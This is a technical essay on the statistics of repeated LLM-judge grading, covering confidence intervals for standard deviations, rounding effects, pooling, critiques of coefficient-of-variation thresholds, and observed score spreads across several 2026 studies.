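*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tests whether chatbots that accept images respond safely over several turns. Its judge scored the same outputs three times for each of several models, and the paper describes the judge as highly consistent because most of the SDs were very small compared with the gaps between models. With only three runs, the true SD could be about six times the reported one. That is harmless when the reported SD is a hundredth of the gap between two models, but when it is a third of the gap, the true SD could be twice the gap, and three runs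 provide little evidence that the models differ.

Comparing two SDs is harder still. If two equally steady judges each grade one document ten times, the ratio of their variances can reach 4.03 by chance at the 95% level, according to NIST, so one SD can be twice the other. With five runs each, one SD can be about three times the other. Showing that one judge is steadier than another on a particular document therefore takes either a very large difference or many more runs.

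These intervals also fail completely when all the runs agree, because their limits are multiples of the estimated SD, which is then 0. Three runs on the flood summary would all return the same score 26% of the time, and five runs 8% of the time. The interval would then run from 0 to 0, although the document's true SD is 0.557.

### Whole-number scales

Most judges return whole numbers, so repeated runs often give identical scores, and a document's spread depends partly on where its unrounded score lies between two grades. Phillips, Toman and Estler (2008), in *Uncertainty Due to Finite Resolution Measurements*, studied the equivalent problem for measuring instruments by simulating readings with normally distributed noise and rounding each to the nearest unit. The table applies the same model to a judge whose noise has an SD of 0.2 grades before rounding.

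| Value before noise and rounding | Long-run mean score | True SD of the scores | Chance that five runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 7.00 | 0.11 | 94% |
| 7.2 | 7.07 | 0.25 | 71% |
| 7.4 | 7.31 | 0.46 | 16% |
| 7.5 | 7.50 | 0.50 | 6% |

The noise is the same in every row, but a document at 7.0 looks almost perfectly stable while one at 7.5 often switches between 7 and 8. Rounding also moves the long-run mean towards the nearest grade, from 7.4 to 7.31 in the third row, and more runs will not correct this.

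If only two neighbouring grades occur, the mean determines the SD, so the SD adds no information for a reader who knows the two grades and the mean. When a fraction p of the runs return the higher grade, the SD is √[p(1 − p)], with k in the divisor. The flood summary's scores were all 7 or 8 and averaged 7.4, so p is 0.4 and the SD is 0.490, as calculated above.

A standard statistical model for graded scales works much like rounding a hidden number, although a language model doesn't literally do this. In the version that Stanford AIMS Lab presents, the grade depends on where a document's quality plus some noise falls among a series of ordered cut points, which vary by grader. A judge that gives a 10 only to very good documents has a high top cut point. Grades change between runs for documents near a cut point, which need not lie halfway between two grades.

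*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured variation before rounding in Jev, a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a given criterion, with 0.5 as the dividing line between pass and fail. Jev judged each pair of answer and criterion five times. Depending on the setup, only 4.2% to 35.8% of the pairs received exactly the same probability every time. The verdicts were much steadier. On a set of chemistry answers, only about 3% of pairs changed verdict at least once, and all of these had an average probability within 0.1 of the dividing line.

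A coarse scale can therefore make a judge look steady by hiding its noise. Phillips and colleagues describe the same problem in manufacturing. Makers of digital calipers usually leave off a digit that would make the tool more accurate, because customers take repeated identical readings as a sign of quality. Phillips and colleagues also show that, over many readings, the noise before rounding never exceeds the larger of the observed SD and 0.29 units, though it can still be well above the observed SD. If a judge's long-run SD on a document is 0.1 grades, the noise in this model could be nearly twice as large, about 0.19 grades, when the document sits exactly on a grade.

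### Pooling over documents

Grading every document 25 times would fix the imprecision of the individual SDs, but pooling is much cheaper. It combines the evidence about spread from all the documents while allowing each document its own mean. With kⱼ runs on document j and an SD of sⱼ, the pooled SD is

s_pooled = √[Σ(kⱼ − 1)sⱼ² / Σ(kⱼ − 1)]

If every document has the same number of runs, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average within-document variance. With two runs per document, it equals √(Σd²/(2n)), where d is the difference between a document's two scores and n is the number of documents.

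The sum Σ(kⱼ − 1) is the number of degrees of freedom, which replaces k − 1 in the interval calculation. NIST's *Analysis of repeatability* gives an example in which a probe measured the resistivity of one wafer six times in each of twelve sessions. The twelve SDs ranged from 0.036 to 0.104, a normal amount of scatter for SDs based on six readings. The pooled SD was 0.079 with 60 degrees of freedom, and its 95% interval is about 0.85 to 1.22 times the estimate.

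Pooling helps checks of language-model judges just as much. *PolicyLLM* (2026), a study of how well language models understand public policy, had judges score ten cases three times each and reported an SD for each case. The true SD for any one case could be from half to six times the reported value. Pooling all ten cases would give 20 degrees of freedom and narrow the interval to between 0.77 and 1.44 times the estimate. Each run's score in that study was the average of at least two judges, so the SDs would probably be larger for a single judge. The plan suggested earlier, with 60 documents and five runs each, gives 240 degrees of freedom and an interval from 0.92 to 1.10 times the estimate.

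These intervals hold only if the documents have similar true spreads. NIST's guide advises testing this before pooling by dividing the largest variance by the smallest and comparing the ratio with a table. That test is useless for most judges, because some documents will have zero variance, making the ratio infinite. A better approach is to group the documents by average score, length or system and pool within each group. If the SD is 0.3 for short documents and 0.9 for long ones, a single pooled SD would be too high for the short documents and too low for the long ones.

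Unequal spreads are likely, because the whole-number effect creates them even when the noise is constant, and the 50-run check in *The Coin Flip Judge?* found large differences between questions. The square root of the average variance is still a meaningful summary, but its chi-square interval will usually be too narrow. A bootstrap does not assume equal spreads. It draws a sample of documents from the original set with replacement, calculates the pooled SD and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

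### Two kinds of average SD

Papers often report an "average SD" without explaining how they calculated it. Some average the documents' SDs, while others take the square root of the average variance.

| Document | Scores | SD | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7, 8, 7 | 0.577 | 0.333 |
| C | 4, 6, 8 | 2.000 | 4.000 |

The mean of the documents' standard deviations is 0.86. The mean of their variances is 1.44, and its square root is 1.20. The square root of the mean variance is always at least as large as the mean standard deviation, because squaring gives more weight to documents whose scores vary more between runs.

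With few runs, the mean of the SDs is also biased low. The variance with k − 1 in the divisor is correct on average, but taking a square root shrinks high values proportionally more than low ones, so the mean of the SDs falls below the square root of the mean variance. Averaging over more documents doesn't help, because each document's SD is biased low. If a thousand documents all had the flood summary's probabilities and a judge graded each three times, the mean of the SDs would be about 0.47 and the root of the mean variance about 0.56, compared with a true SD of 0.557. The mean of the SDs would be 16% too low, more than the 11% in the table for normal scores, because so many of the three-run SDs are exactly zero.

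Both conventions appear in published work. *The Coin Flip Judge?* takes the root of an average variance, √0.359 = 0.60 points, and doubles it to get a 95% margin of ±1.2 points for a single score. *MÖVE* averages the SDs of individual samples over ten runs and reports values from 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric. The SD across three different judges is 0.100 to 0.221, so *MÖVE* concludes that changing the judge changes scores two to four times as much as repeating a run. On average, an SD from three values underestimates the true SD by more than an SD from ten does, so the real ratio is probably about a tenth higher. That doesn't alter the conclusion here, but the same mismatch in the number of values could reverse a closer comparison.

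For most purposes, the square root of the mean variance is the better choice. It has almost no small-sample bias when there are many documents, and later calculations about averages and differences can use the variances directly. The mean of the SDs is closer to the variation on a typical document, but a paper that reports it should at least state the number of runs.

### What an average hides

Neither average shows whether a judge is slightly unsteady everywhere or very unsteady on a few documents. One judge might have an SD of 0.5 on each of 100 documents, and another might have 0.1 on 96 of them and 2.45 on the other four. The root of the mean variance is 0.5 for both, but the second judge's scores are nearly useless on those four documents and excellent on the rest.

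Averaging the scores before measuring their spread hides even more of the variation. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) repeated the grading for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, without changing the prompts, the responses or the judge's setup. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by about one point.

In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, a judge graded 9,045 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. The five averages were between 0.2794 and 0.2811, and 88% of the answers received the same score every time. Dividing the range of 0.0017 by 2.33 gives an SD of about 0.0007 for the average. If the errors on different answers are independent, multiplying by √9,045 ≈ 95 gives an SD of roughly 0.07 for one answer. If nearly all of that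 variation came from the 12% of answers whose scores changed, the SD for one of those answers was around 0.2. This estimate is crude because it starts from a single five-run range, but it implies that the errors on some answers are almost as large as the average score of 0.28. *ListQA* calls the measure highly reproducible, which is fair for the averages but overstates how reproducible the scores of individual answers are.

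### Quantiles and the share within a tolerance

A stability check should therefore report how the spread varies across documents as well as its average. The median, 90th percentile and maximum of the documents' ranges fit on one line. "Median 0, 90th percentile 1, maximum 4" describes a judge that usually repeats its score, sometimes shifts by a grade and occasionally gives the same document very different scores. Someone should then read the document with the range of 4 and the judge's replies to it, because the cause may be a parsing error or a rubric that can be read two ways.

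Extreme quantiles of the per-document SDs need some caution when there are few runs. Even if every document had the same true SD and normal scores, about 5% of five-run SDs would be more than 1.5 times the true value, and another 5% would be less than 0.42 times it. Some documents look volatile only by chance, and a few new runs on the volatile-looking documents will show which.

The share of documents whose repeated scores agree within a tolerance is easier still to interpret. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses the strictest tolerance, zero. Two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each response three times from 0 to 100, and "exact consistency" is the percentage of responses that received the same whole number all three times. This is a harsh test on such a fine scale, because a judge that alternates between 71 and 72 fails it, although the same variation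 would probably not show up on a scale of 1 to 10.

A positive tolerance deals with this, and its size should depend on how people will use the scores. If a company sends every document that scores below 6 to a human editor, a difference of one point can change whether an editor sees a document near that threshold. If the company only sorts documents into good, middling and bad, one point seldom matters. *PolicyLLM* uses a tolerance of one point during grading. Two judges score each response from 0 to 5, and a third judge also scores it if their scores differ by more than that. The same rule would work equally well for two runs of one judge.

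Like the range, the share of documents on which all runs agree depends on the number of runs, and it falls as runs are added. Counting pairs of runs avoids this problem. The pairwise measure is the fraction of a document's pairs of runs whose scores differ by no more than the tolerance, averaged over all documents. The five runs on the flood summary form ten pairs, of which four have identical scores and all ten are within one grade. In the long run, two runs on this document agree exactly 48.5% of the time and come within one grade 96.5% of the time. The pairwise measure estimates these same percentages whether a check uses three runs or ten.

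### Totals made from several criteria

Many published scores combine marks on several criteria, and the total usually varies less than its parts. If the errors on different criteria are independent, their variances add after multiplication by the squared weights:

SD of total = √(w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + …)

If m criteria have independent errors and equal SDs, the SD of their plain average is the SD of one criterion divided by √m. Yang and colleagues' formula for grading literature surveys gives a weight of 0.1 to each of eight criteria and about 0.067 to each of three others. If every criterion had an SD of 0.5 and the errors were independent, the total would have an SD of 0.15.

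Independence is often a poor assumption. When a judge marks all the criteria in one reply, a single observation in its reasoning, such as that a figure is missing, can lower several marks together. If the errors on every pair of criteria had a correlation of 0.3, the SD of the total in this example would be 0.30, twice its value under independence. With perfect correlation it would be 0.5, and combining eleven criteria would not reduce it. Marking each criterion in a separate call should bring the errors closer to independence, but it costs more.

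The safest method is to calculate the total for each run and take the SD of those totals. This SD already reflects any correlation between the errors, so there is no need to guess the correlation. Comparing this SD with the result of the formula shows how strong the correlation is. The SDs of the individual criteria are still worth reporting, because a very unstable criterion may have little effect on the total but be the one a reader cares about.

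Exact agreement is a poor measure for totals because it can make a total look unstable even when its SD is small. If two runs agree on each of eleven criteria 80% of the time, independently, they agree on all eleven only about 9% of the time. The tolerance for counting two totals as in agreement should therefore be at least the amount the total changes when one criterion moves by one grade.

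## The coefficient of variation and its thresholds

Many papers give a judge's spread as a percentage. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

CV = SD / mean × 100%

The five runs on the flood summary have an SD of 0.548 and a mean of 7.4, so their CV is 7.4%. (The match between the mean and the CV is a coincidence.) According to *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, Karl Pearson introduced the measure in 1896. Laboratories use it to describe how closely repeated runs of an assay, a test for the amount of a substance, agree. Papers on language-model judges use the CV and limits such as 5% and 10%, both taken from laboratory work, but the reasons for dividing by the mean rarely apply to grades.

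### Why laboratories divide by the mean

In many laboratory measurements, the error grows with the amount present. *Application of ddPCR for diagnosis and treatment monitoring of visceral leishmaniasis patients* tested a method that counts copies of a parasite's DNA. Three separate assays of a sample with a high parasite load averaged about 177,000 copies, with an SD of 14,589. For a sample with a thousandth of that load, the average was 149 copies and the SD was 6. The SD fell by a factor of more than 2,000, while the CV only fell from 8.2% to 4.1%. A CV of 3 to 8% describes the method fairly well across the four samples with the highest loads, which no single SD could do.

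CAUL OER Collective's *9.5 Measurement reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives the same reason for using the CV. *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers* puts it formally. If each measurement is the true value multiplied by a random factor, the logarithms of the measurements have the same SD, σ, at every level. When that factor follows a log-normal distribution,

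CV = √[exp(σ²) − 1]

For small errors the CV is almost equal to σ.

The other condition is a true zero, meaning that a reading of 0 represents none of the quantity. *Medical Diagnostic Tests* restricts the CV to such scales. The Celsius scale doesn't have a true zero. A thermometer with an SD of 0.5 °C has a CV of 2.5% in a room at 20 °C. In Fahrenheit the same readings have a CV of 1.3%, and in kelvin, which does have a true zero, 0.17%.

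### What happens with grades

A scale of 1 to 10 has no true zero. A grade of 1 doesn't mean an absence of quality, and an 8 isn't twice as good as a 4. The CV also depends on how the grades are numbered, which is a choice. Some grading systems start at 0 or use 1 for the best work.

| Numbering | Scores of the five runs | Mean | SD | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10, 10 is best | 7, 8, 7, 7, 8 | 7.4 | 0.548 | 7.4% |
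| 0 to 9, 9 is best | 6, 7, 6, 6, 7 | 6.4 | 0.548 | 8.6% |
| 1 to 10, 1 is best | 4, 3, 4, 4, 3 | 3.6 | 0.548 | 15.2% |

The judge is the same in every row, but a developer who set a limit of 10% would accept it under the first two numberings and reject it under the third.

Some judges produce percentages, such as the share of claims that a response contains. These do have a true zero, but their CV still depends on whether a paper reports passes or failures. If a response passes 90% of its claims with an SD of one percentage point, the CV is 1.1%. If the paper reported the share of failed claims instead, the SD would be the same but the mean would be 10%, giving a CV of 10%.

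There is also little reason to expect the error to grow in proportion to the grade. On a scale of 1 to 10, the SD of many runs with mean m can't exceed √[(m − 1)(10 − m)]. This limit is 4.5 in the middle of the scale and 2.1 at a mean of 1.5 or 9.5. Most judges stay well below it, but the spread must still eventually shrink towards the top of the scale, where a proportional error would be largest. The effect of rounding to whole grades doesn't grow with the grade either.

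Anyone with data from a repeated-grading check can test whether the SD grows in proportion to the mean by grouping the documents by mean score and pooling the SD within each group. If the SD for documents around 9 is about three times the SD for documents around 3, the CV is a sensible summary. If the two are similar, the SD is the right summary, and dividing it by the mean only adds confusion.

When the SD is the same for all documents, weak ones get larger CVs than strong ones. In the comparison of literature surveys by Yang and colleagues, their own system averaged 9.300 for relevance, while LiRA, a system they tested it against, averaged 1.355. If the judge's SD on this criterion were 0.2 for both, the CVs would be 2.2% and 14.8%, and its scores would seem almost seven times as variable for LiRA's surveys. That difference would come entirely from LiRA's low mean, which is already in the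 results table.

A severe judge also has a higher CV than a lenient one with the same SD, because its mean score is lower. If the most lenient of Sunkavalli's judges averaged 700 and the harshest averaged 219 points less, both with an SD of 40, their CVs would be 5.7% and 8.3%.

A paper that reports "the CV" of a judge over many documents is also ambiguous, because it could mean any of three quantities. Suppose one document has a mean score of 9, another has a mean of 2, and each has an SD of 0.5. Their CVs are 5.6% and 25%, which average 15%. Dividing the pooled SD by the overall mean of 5.5 gives 9%. *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers* averages the squared CVs, and the square root of that average is 18%.

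### An index with a mean near zero

Because the CV divides by the mean, it is most misleading when the mean can be close to zero. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, reports CVs of roughly 40 to 90%, and one of 224%, for an index of how far models move towards one another's scores. CVs this large would be alarming for a quality score.

The study used TRUST, a system that rates political statements from −2 to +2 on factual argument, on respect for others and on emotional appeal. Three language models rate each statement, one as a critical reader, one as a balanced reader and one as a charitable reader. If their scores differ enough, each model sees the scores and reasoning of the other two and may revise its own scores. For every model and every dimension, Dietrich then calculates

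signal = (revised score − first score) × sign(peers' mean − first score)

The sign is +1 if the other two models' average first score was higher than the model's own and −1 if it was lower. Dietrich leaves out cases where the two were equal. The index, the Identity Bias Coefficient, is the average of these signals.

In one example, GPT-5.2 first scored a claim about the minimum wage 0 for factual argument, while its peers scored it −1 and 0. Their average of −0.5 was below GPT-5.2's score, so the sign is −1. GPT-5.2 then lowered its score by one point, which makes the signal (−1) × (−1) = +1, a move towards its peers. A model that keeps its score contributes 0, and one that moves away from its peers contributes a negative number. The index can therefore be negative or zero, and the CV is undefined at zero.

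Dietrich ran 30 statements five times in each condition at a temperature of 0.3. The table gives the results for one condition in which the models could see which model had written each set of scores. Its last column shows each published SD divided by the corresponding published mean.

| Models in the three roles | Mean index | SD | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.190 | 86% |
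| One of each | 0.354 | 0.202 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.407 | 0.265 | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.644 | 0.294 | 46% |

Claude had the smallest SD and the largest CV, while GPT-5.2 had the largest SD and the smallest CV. Someone who looked only at the CVs would conclude that Claude was the least consistent. Its CV was high because the CV divides the SD by the mean movement towards peers, and Claude's mean movement was the smallest.

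The 224% CV is for a statement about the carbon footprint of electric vehicles. Dietrich attributes it to uncertainty in how the models revise their scores, but probably only one of the five runs showed any net movement. If four runs return 0 and the fifth returns x, the mean is x/5, the SD is x/√5, and the CV is √5, or 224%. This is also the largest CV that five non-negative numbers can have. It is the same for any positive x, so it doesn't show how large the movement was.

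Laboratories run into the same problem. In the parasite study, the CV between assays was 100% for the weakest dilution, although it was below 8% for all five stronger ones. (These CVs are for logarithms of the counts. On the raw counts, the CV for the strongest sample was 8.2%, compared with 0.76% on the logarithms, so even here the choice of scale matters.)

### Where 5% and 10% come from

Laboratory limits depend on the field and on what changes between measurements. For assays, *Medical Diagnostic Tests* gives 10% as the usual limit when a laboratory repeats a sample within one run and 15% when it compares separate runs. *Detecting and Quantifying Variability in Mass Spectrometry-Based Metabolomics Datasets* reports limits of about 15 to 30% for metabolomics, the measurement of many small molecules at once.

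*RLEP LAMP for the laboratory confirmation of leprosy*, a study of a DNA test, classes a CV of up to 5% as low and up to 20% as medium when the test is repeated on different days. Within a single run, it classes a CV of up to 10% as low. Regrading a document on one afternoon is closer to repeating the test within a single run. In both cases, "low" is the best of three categories rather than the minimum standard for an acceptable result.

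Yang and colleagues call their judge's CV "well below the 5% threshold" and cite three works on the CV. One is an 1897 paper by Pearson about spurious correlations between ratios. The other two are more relevant, but neither sets such a threshold.

Reed, Lynn and Meade's *Use of Coefficient of Variation in Assessing Variability of Quantitative Assays* (2002) relates an assay's CV to how often two measurements of the same sample will differ by a given factor. Under the log-normal model, the probability of a difference by a factor of f or more is

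2 × [1 − Φ(ln f / (σ√2))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a CV of 5%, about 1% of pairs differ by a factor of 1.2 or more. With a CV of 10%, about 20% do. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the difference that the laboratory needs to detect. A test for a fourfold rise in antibodies can tolerate a much larger CV than a test for a 20% change.

Shoukri, Elkum and Walter (2006), in *Interval estimation and optimal design for the within-subject coefficient of variation*, ask how many subjects and repeated measurements a study needs. They simulate CVs of 4, 10 and 20%, and in one example they describe 4% as high reliability, but only as the starting value for a sample-size calculation. They also assume that the error has the same SD for every subject and divide this SD by the average over all subjects, so the CV depends on who is in the study. Adding weak documents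 to a judge's sample would lower the average score and so raise the CV, even if the judge graded every document as consistently as before.

A 5% limit on the CV can pass one set of whole-number grades and fail another that varies by the same amount. Suppose one run out of five differs from the others by one grade. Four 9s and a 10 have a CV of 4.9% and pass, but four 9s and an 8 have a CV of 5.1% and fail, as do four 3s and a 4, with a CV of 14%.

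### A limit of 0.10 for prompt wording

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, set a limit of 0.10, or 10%, for a different quantity. They tested whether trivial changes to a prompt alter how a judge grades. Seven judges graded the same material at temperature 0 with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

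Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of the pupils from the properties of the questions. In the version for graded scores, each document has a hidden quality θ, and the probability that it receives a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(θ − βₖ)])

Here βₖ is the cut point for grade k, and α determines how sharply the judge distinguishes documents on either side of it. Each prompt version has its own α and cut points, but θ stays the same. For each of the four prompt versions, Choi and colleagues group the documents by score, calculate the variance of θ within each group and average these variances. A small average means that documents with the same score have similar quality. The CV is the SD of the four averages divided by their mean.

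A variance has a true zero, so this use of the CV avoids the numbering problem. But this CV doesn't measure how far the scores move. If a typing error made the judge raise every score by one grade, and no score was already at the top, each group would contain the same documents as before and the CV would be 0.

Choi and colleagues justify the limit of 0.10 in two ways. They call it a common benchmark in analytical chemistry, citing Reed, Lynn and Meade, and in clinical epidemiology. They also use Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at least 75% of values lie within two SDs of the mean, whatever their distribution. At a CV of 0.10, two SDs are 20% of the mean. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't support 0.10 over any other limit, because the same inequality puts at least 75% of values within 10% of the mean at a CV of 0.05 and within 40% at 0.20.

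No judge met the paper's standards on every criterion. For text, most CVs were below 0.30 and several were below 0.10, with the lowest generally for summaries. For images, they ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, so none passed. The larger of two related models often scored text more consistently. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o had a CV of 0.06 and GPT-4o-mini had one of 0.60. More detailed instructions also tended to lower the CV. On the naturalness of dialogue, they reduced GPT-4o's CV from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking the model to reason first reduced it to 0.01. Reasoning did not always help. On coherence, Llama 4 Scout's CV fell from 0.33 to 0.25 with detailed instructions, then rose to 0.53 with reasoning.

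All of these models are old, and each CV was calculated from only four prompt versions. With four normally distributed values, the 95% confidence interval for the true SD runs from 0.57 to 3.73 times the estimate. Even ignoring error in the mean, a measured CV of 0.09 is compatible with a true value between about 0.05 and 0.34. A measured CV slightly below the 0.10 limit is therefore weak evidence that the true CV is below it.

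### When a CV is useful

Most people with scientific training know the CV. Because it has no unit, researchers can use it to compare variation in very different measurements. For example, *Comparison of intra-individual coefficients of variation on the paired sampling data* uses it to compare the consistency of two pain measures with different scales.

The CV can also show differences that are hard to see in other measures of reliability. Shoukri and colleagues use data from three patients with multiple sclerosis, whose brain lesions an operator measured ten times by hand and ten times with a partly automated method. The intraclass correlation, the share of all variance that comes from real differences between patients, was 0.966 for the manual method and 0.999 for the partly automated one. Both count as excellent because the patients' lesions differed so much in size. The CVs differed much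 more clearly, at 6.5% and 1.2%. So did the SDs, at about 1.2 and 0.19 cubic centimetres.

The CV works best for comparing judges that grade the same documents on the same scale and have similar mean scores. If two judges average 7.4 and 7.6, the ratio of their CVs is within 3% of the ratio of their SDs, so both measures lead to the same conclusion. The CV also suits some other quantities in a judge experiment, such as reply length or the cost of a grading, because they have a true zero and their variation probably grows with their size.

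### Better things to divide by

A percentage that doesn't depend on the numbering needs a different divisor. One option is the length of the scale:

SD as a share of the scale = SD / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

For the flood summary, dividing the SD by the length of the scale gives 0.548/9 = 6.1% under all three numberings in the table above. (A scale from 1 to 10 has a length of 9.) This ratio also makes different scales comparable. Suppose a document has a mean of 4 and an SD of 0.4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Converting the scores to a scale of 0 to 100 changes the mean to 75 and the SD to 10. The CV rises from 10% to 13%, but the SD is 10% of the scale's length in both cases.

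The weakness of this measure is that many judges use only part of their scale. If nearly every document scores between 6 and 9, an SD of 0.548 is 18% of that range. A paper should therefore report the lowest and highest scores the judge normally gives, along with the SD in grades. If a paper gives only a CV and a mean, multiplying them gives the SD, provided the CV is a pooled SD divided by that same mean.

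When comparing systems, it is most useful to divide the standard deviation (SD) by the gap between the systems' average scores. Yang and colleagues' top two systems were 0.27 points apart. At a mean of 8.2, a judge that just met a 5% limit on the coefficient of variation would have an SD of 0.41 on a single survey, about one and a half times that gap. The 5% limit does not depend on the gap or on the number of surveys in each system's average.

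This comparison is also more useful than the CVs for interpreting the TRUST results. Dietrich tested whether the index changed when the models could no longer see one another's names. The largest change was 0.087, for GPT-5.2, whose SDs were about three times as large (0.268 with names and 0.240 without). None of the changes reached two standard errors, and Dietrich treats them only as indications of direction.

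## How large the spread is in practice

In some published checks, judges repeat their scores almost perfectly. In others, a judge gives an answer the lowest possible score in one run and the highest in another. These results mostly describe different quantities. A single grading of one document on a numeric scale has a standard deviation of about 4 to 7% of the scale's length, or roughly 0.35 to 0.6 points on a scale of 1 to 10, in the few studies that allow the calculation. Averages over a whole benchmark vary much less, and scores for the worst-case documents vary much more.

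### Single scores

*The Coin Flip Judge?* has the longest series of repeated scores. Its two judges scored two answers to each of 29 questions from 1 to 10, at temperature 1. Each judge scored each answer on its own 50 times, for a total of 5,800 scores. The SD within a question was 0.60 points, or 6.7% of the scale's length. The study deliberately used good answers that were hard to tell apart, and their averages were 9.3 and 9.4. The SD therefore describes the top of the scale and may not hold for mediocre answers.

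This estimate is probably also a little too high. The intraclass correlation was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini, so noise made up about 42% and 23% of the variance in their scores. The study's overall noise share should lie between these two values, but it is 44.7%, most likely because the overall calculation counted some differences between the judges, or between the two answers to a question, as noise. If both judges' scores had the same total variance, the correlations would imply noise SDs of about 0.58 and 0.43 points.

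An intraclass correlation depends on how much the answers differ as well as on the judges' noise. These answers were nearly all good, so the low correlations don't mean that the judges were unusually erratic. With the same noise of 0.60 points and answers whose long-run means had an SD of 2 points, the correlation would be 0.92.

Two other studies give similar figures on other scales. In *MÖVE*, the average SDs over ten runs are 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4.3 to 5.4% of its length. *PolicyLLM* lists every score from its check of ten answers, so readers can recalculate the SDs. Recalculating them shows that six of the nine published SDs above zero use k in the divisor and the other three use k − 1. With k − 1 throughout, the pooled SD is 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 5, or 3.9% of its length. The largest range for any answer was half a point.

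*PolicyLLM* calls these SDs "exceptionally low", but they describe averages from judges drawn at random from a pool of four, not the spread of a single judge. The scores include 4.33, 3.67 and 4.67. Two judges who score in half points can't produce those averages, so a third judge must have joined in those runs. The rules allowed a third judge only when the first two were more than a point apart, so individual judges clearly disagreed by much more than 0.19.

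### Answers that score 0 in one run and 1 in another

Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, tested five judges on questions people had asked a company's chatbot. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each scored the chatbot's answers from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. Completeness scores generally varied most. Lau plots the standard deviations without printing their values and doesn't state the number of answers, so it isn't possible to calculate a typical spread to compare with the other studies.

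Lowering the temperature to 0 made both GPT models' scores more consistent, and Gemini's even more so. It hardly helped the Claude models, and Haiku's average SD for completeness was higher at 0 than at 1. Lau describes Gemini's results inconsistently, writing in one place that its SD fell to zero, in another that it fell to nearly zero in several cases, and in the summary of the results that no model was fully deterministic. Even an SD of exactly zero over ten runs wouldn't prove that a model is deterministic.

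At temperature 1, Gemini gave most answers an accuracy score of 1 in nearly every run, but it gave a few answers 0 in some runs and 1 in others. Five 0s and five 1s have an SD of 0.53, the largest possible for ten scores on this scale. Gemini's accuracy and relevance scores otherwise varied little, so a user who saw only the typical spread would not know that some answers could receive either extreme.

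The prompt may have contributed to these jumps. The judge was instructed to give 0 on every criterion if the chatbot said it didn't know or couldn't find the information, and some answers could be read either way. For instance, when the chatbot declined to supply a diagram and explained why, Gemini scored the answer 1 for completeness, while a GPT model gave it 0.5. Lau did not test other prompts, so this explanation is a guess. Replies that broke the required format also led to some invalid or miscalculated scores, and any left in the data would have added to the spread.

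A swing from 0 to 1 matters a great deal to a company that uses the score to decide how to handle a customer's query. Lau points out that users can learn to ignore a judge that is always wrong about an answer, which makes it easier to manage than one that alternates between right and wrong.

### Marks for a whole assignment

Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, measured the spread in total scores. They built a grader for Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, plots and written analysis, and used it in a university machine learning course. Four OpenAI models each graded 23 students' submissions for the same 26-question homework five times.

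With gpt-4.1, 15 of the 23 students received the same total in all five runs, and no student's total varied by more than 1 point. With gpt-4.1-mini, 11 students received identical totals and the largest range was 3 points. With gpt-5, only three students received identical totals and the largest range was 5 points. With gpt-5-mini, the number was also three and the largest range was 6.5 points.

The paper doesn't give the total marks available for this homework, so it's unclear how serious a range of 6.5 points is. The archived lab tests that the researchers also regraded carried between 100 and 155 marks. If the homework was out of 100, a 6.5-point range could easily change a letter grade.

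Each of these is the largest of 23 ranges, so it is larger than the typical spread. If every student's total had the same normally distributed noise, the largest of 23 ranges, each taken over five runs, would average about 4.2 standard deviations. The standard deviation would then be about 1.2 points for gpt-5 and 1.5 for gpt-5-mini. This estimate doesn't work for gpt-4.1, because most of its ranges were zero.

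Hajizada and colleagues attribute the difference to temperature. The gpt-4.1 models accept a temperature of 0, while the gpt-5 models in the study required at least 1. This is plausible, but the models differ in other ways too, and the study lacks a control that runs gpt-4.1 at temperature 1. Temperature also can't explain why gpt-4.1-mini was less steady than gpt-4.1.

For gpt-4.1, run-to-run variation was probably a smaller problem than disagreement with the teaching staff. On the nine archived lab tests, its totals differed from the staff's by an average of 4.3 points on the best test and 26.3 on the worst. The lab tests and the homework are different assignments, so the comparison is rough, but even 4.3 points is well above the largest range between runs in the homework check.

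### Verdicts

Judges that choose between two labels look much steadier. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, combined twelve models with three prompts and ran each combination five times at temperature 0. The judges labelled 534 examples, for instance as harmful or not harmful. The lowest agreement between runs for any combination was 95.54%, and the type of prompt made almost no difference.

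The paper doesn't specify whether that figure is the share of examples with the same verdict in all five runs or the average agreement between pairs of runs. In the first case, the verdict changed at least once for about 24 of the 534 examples. In the second, it changed for between 40 and 60, because one differing verdict out of five makes four of the ten pairs disagree, and a split of three to two makes six disagree. Either way, the least consistent judge gave the same label every time to nearly nine in ten examples or more.

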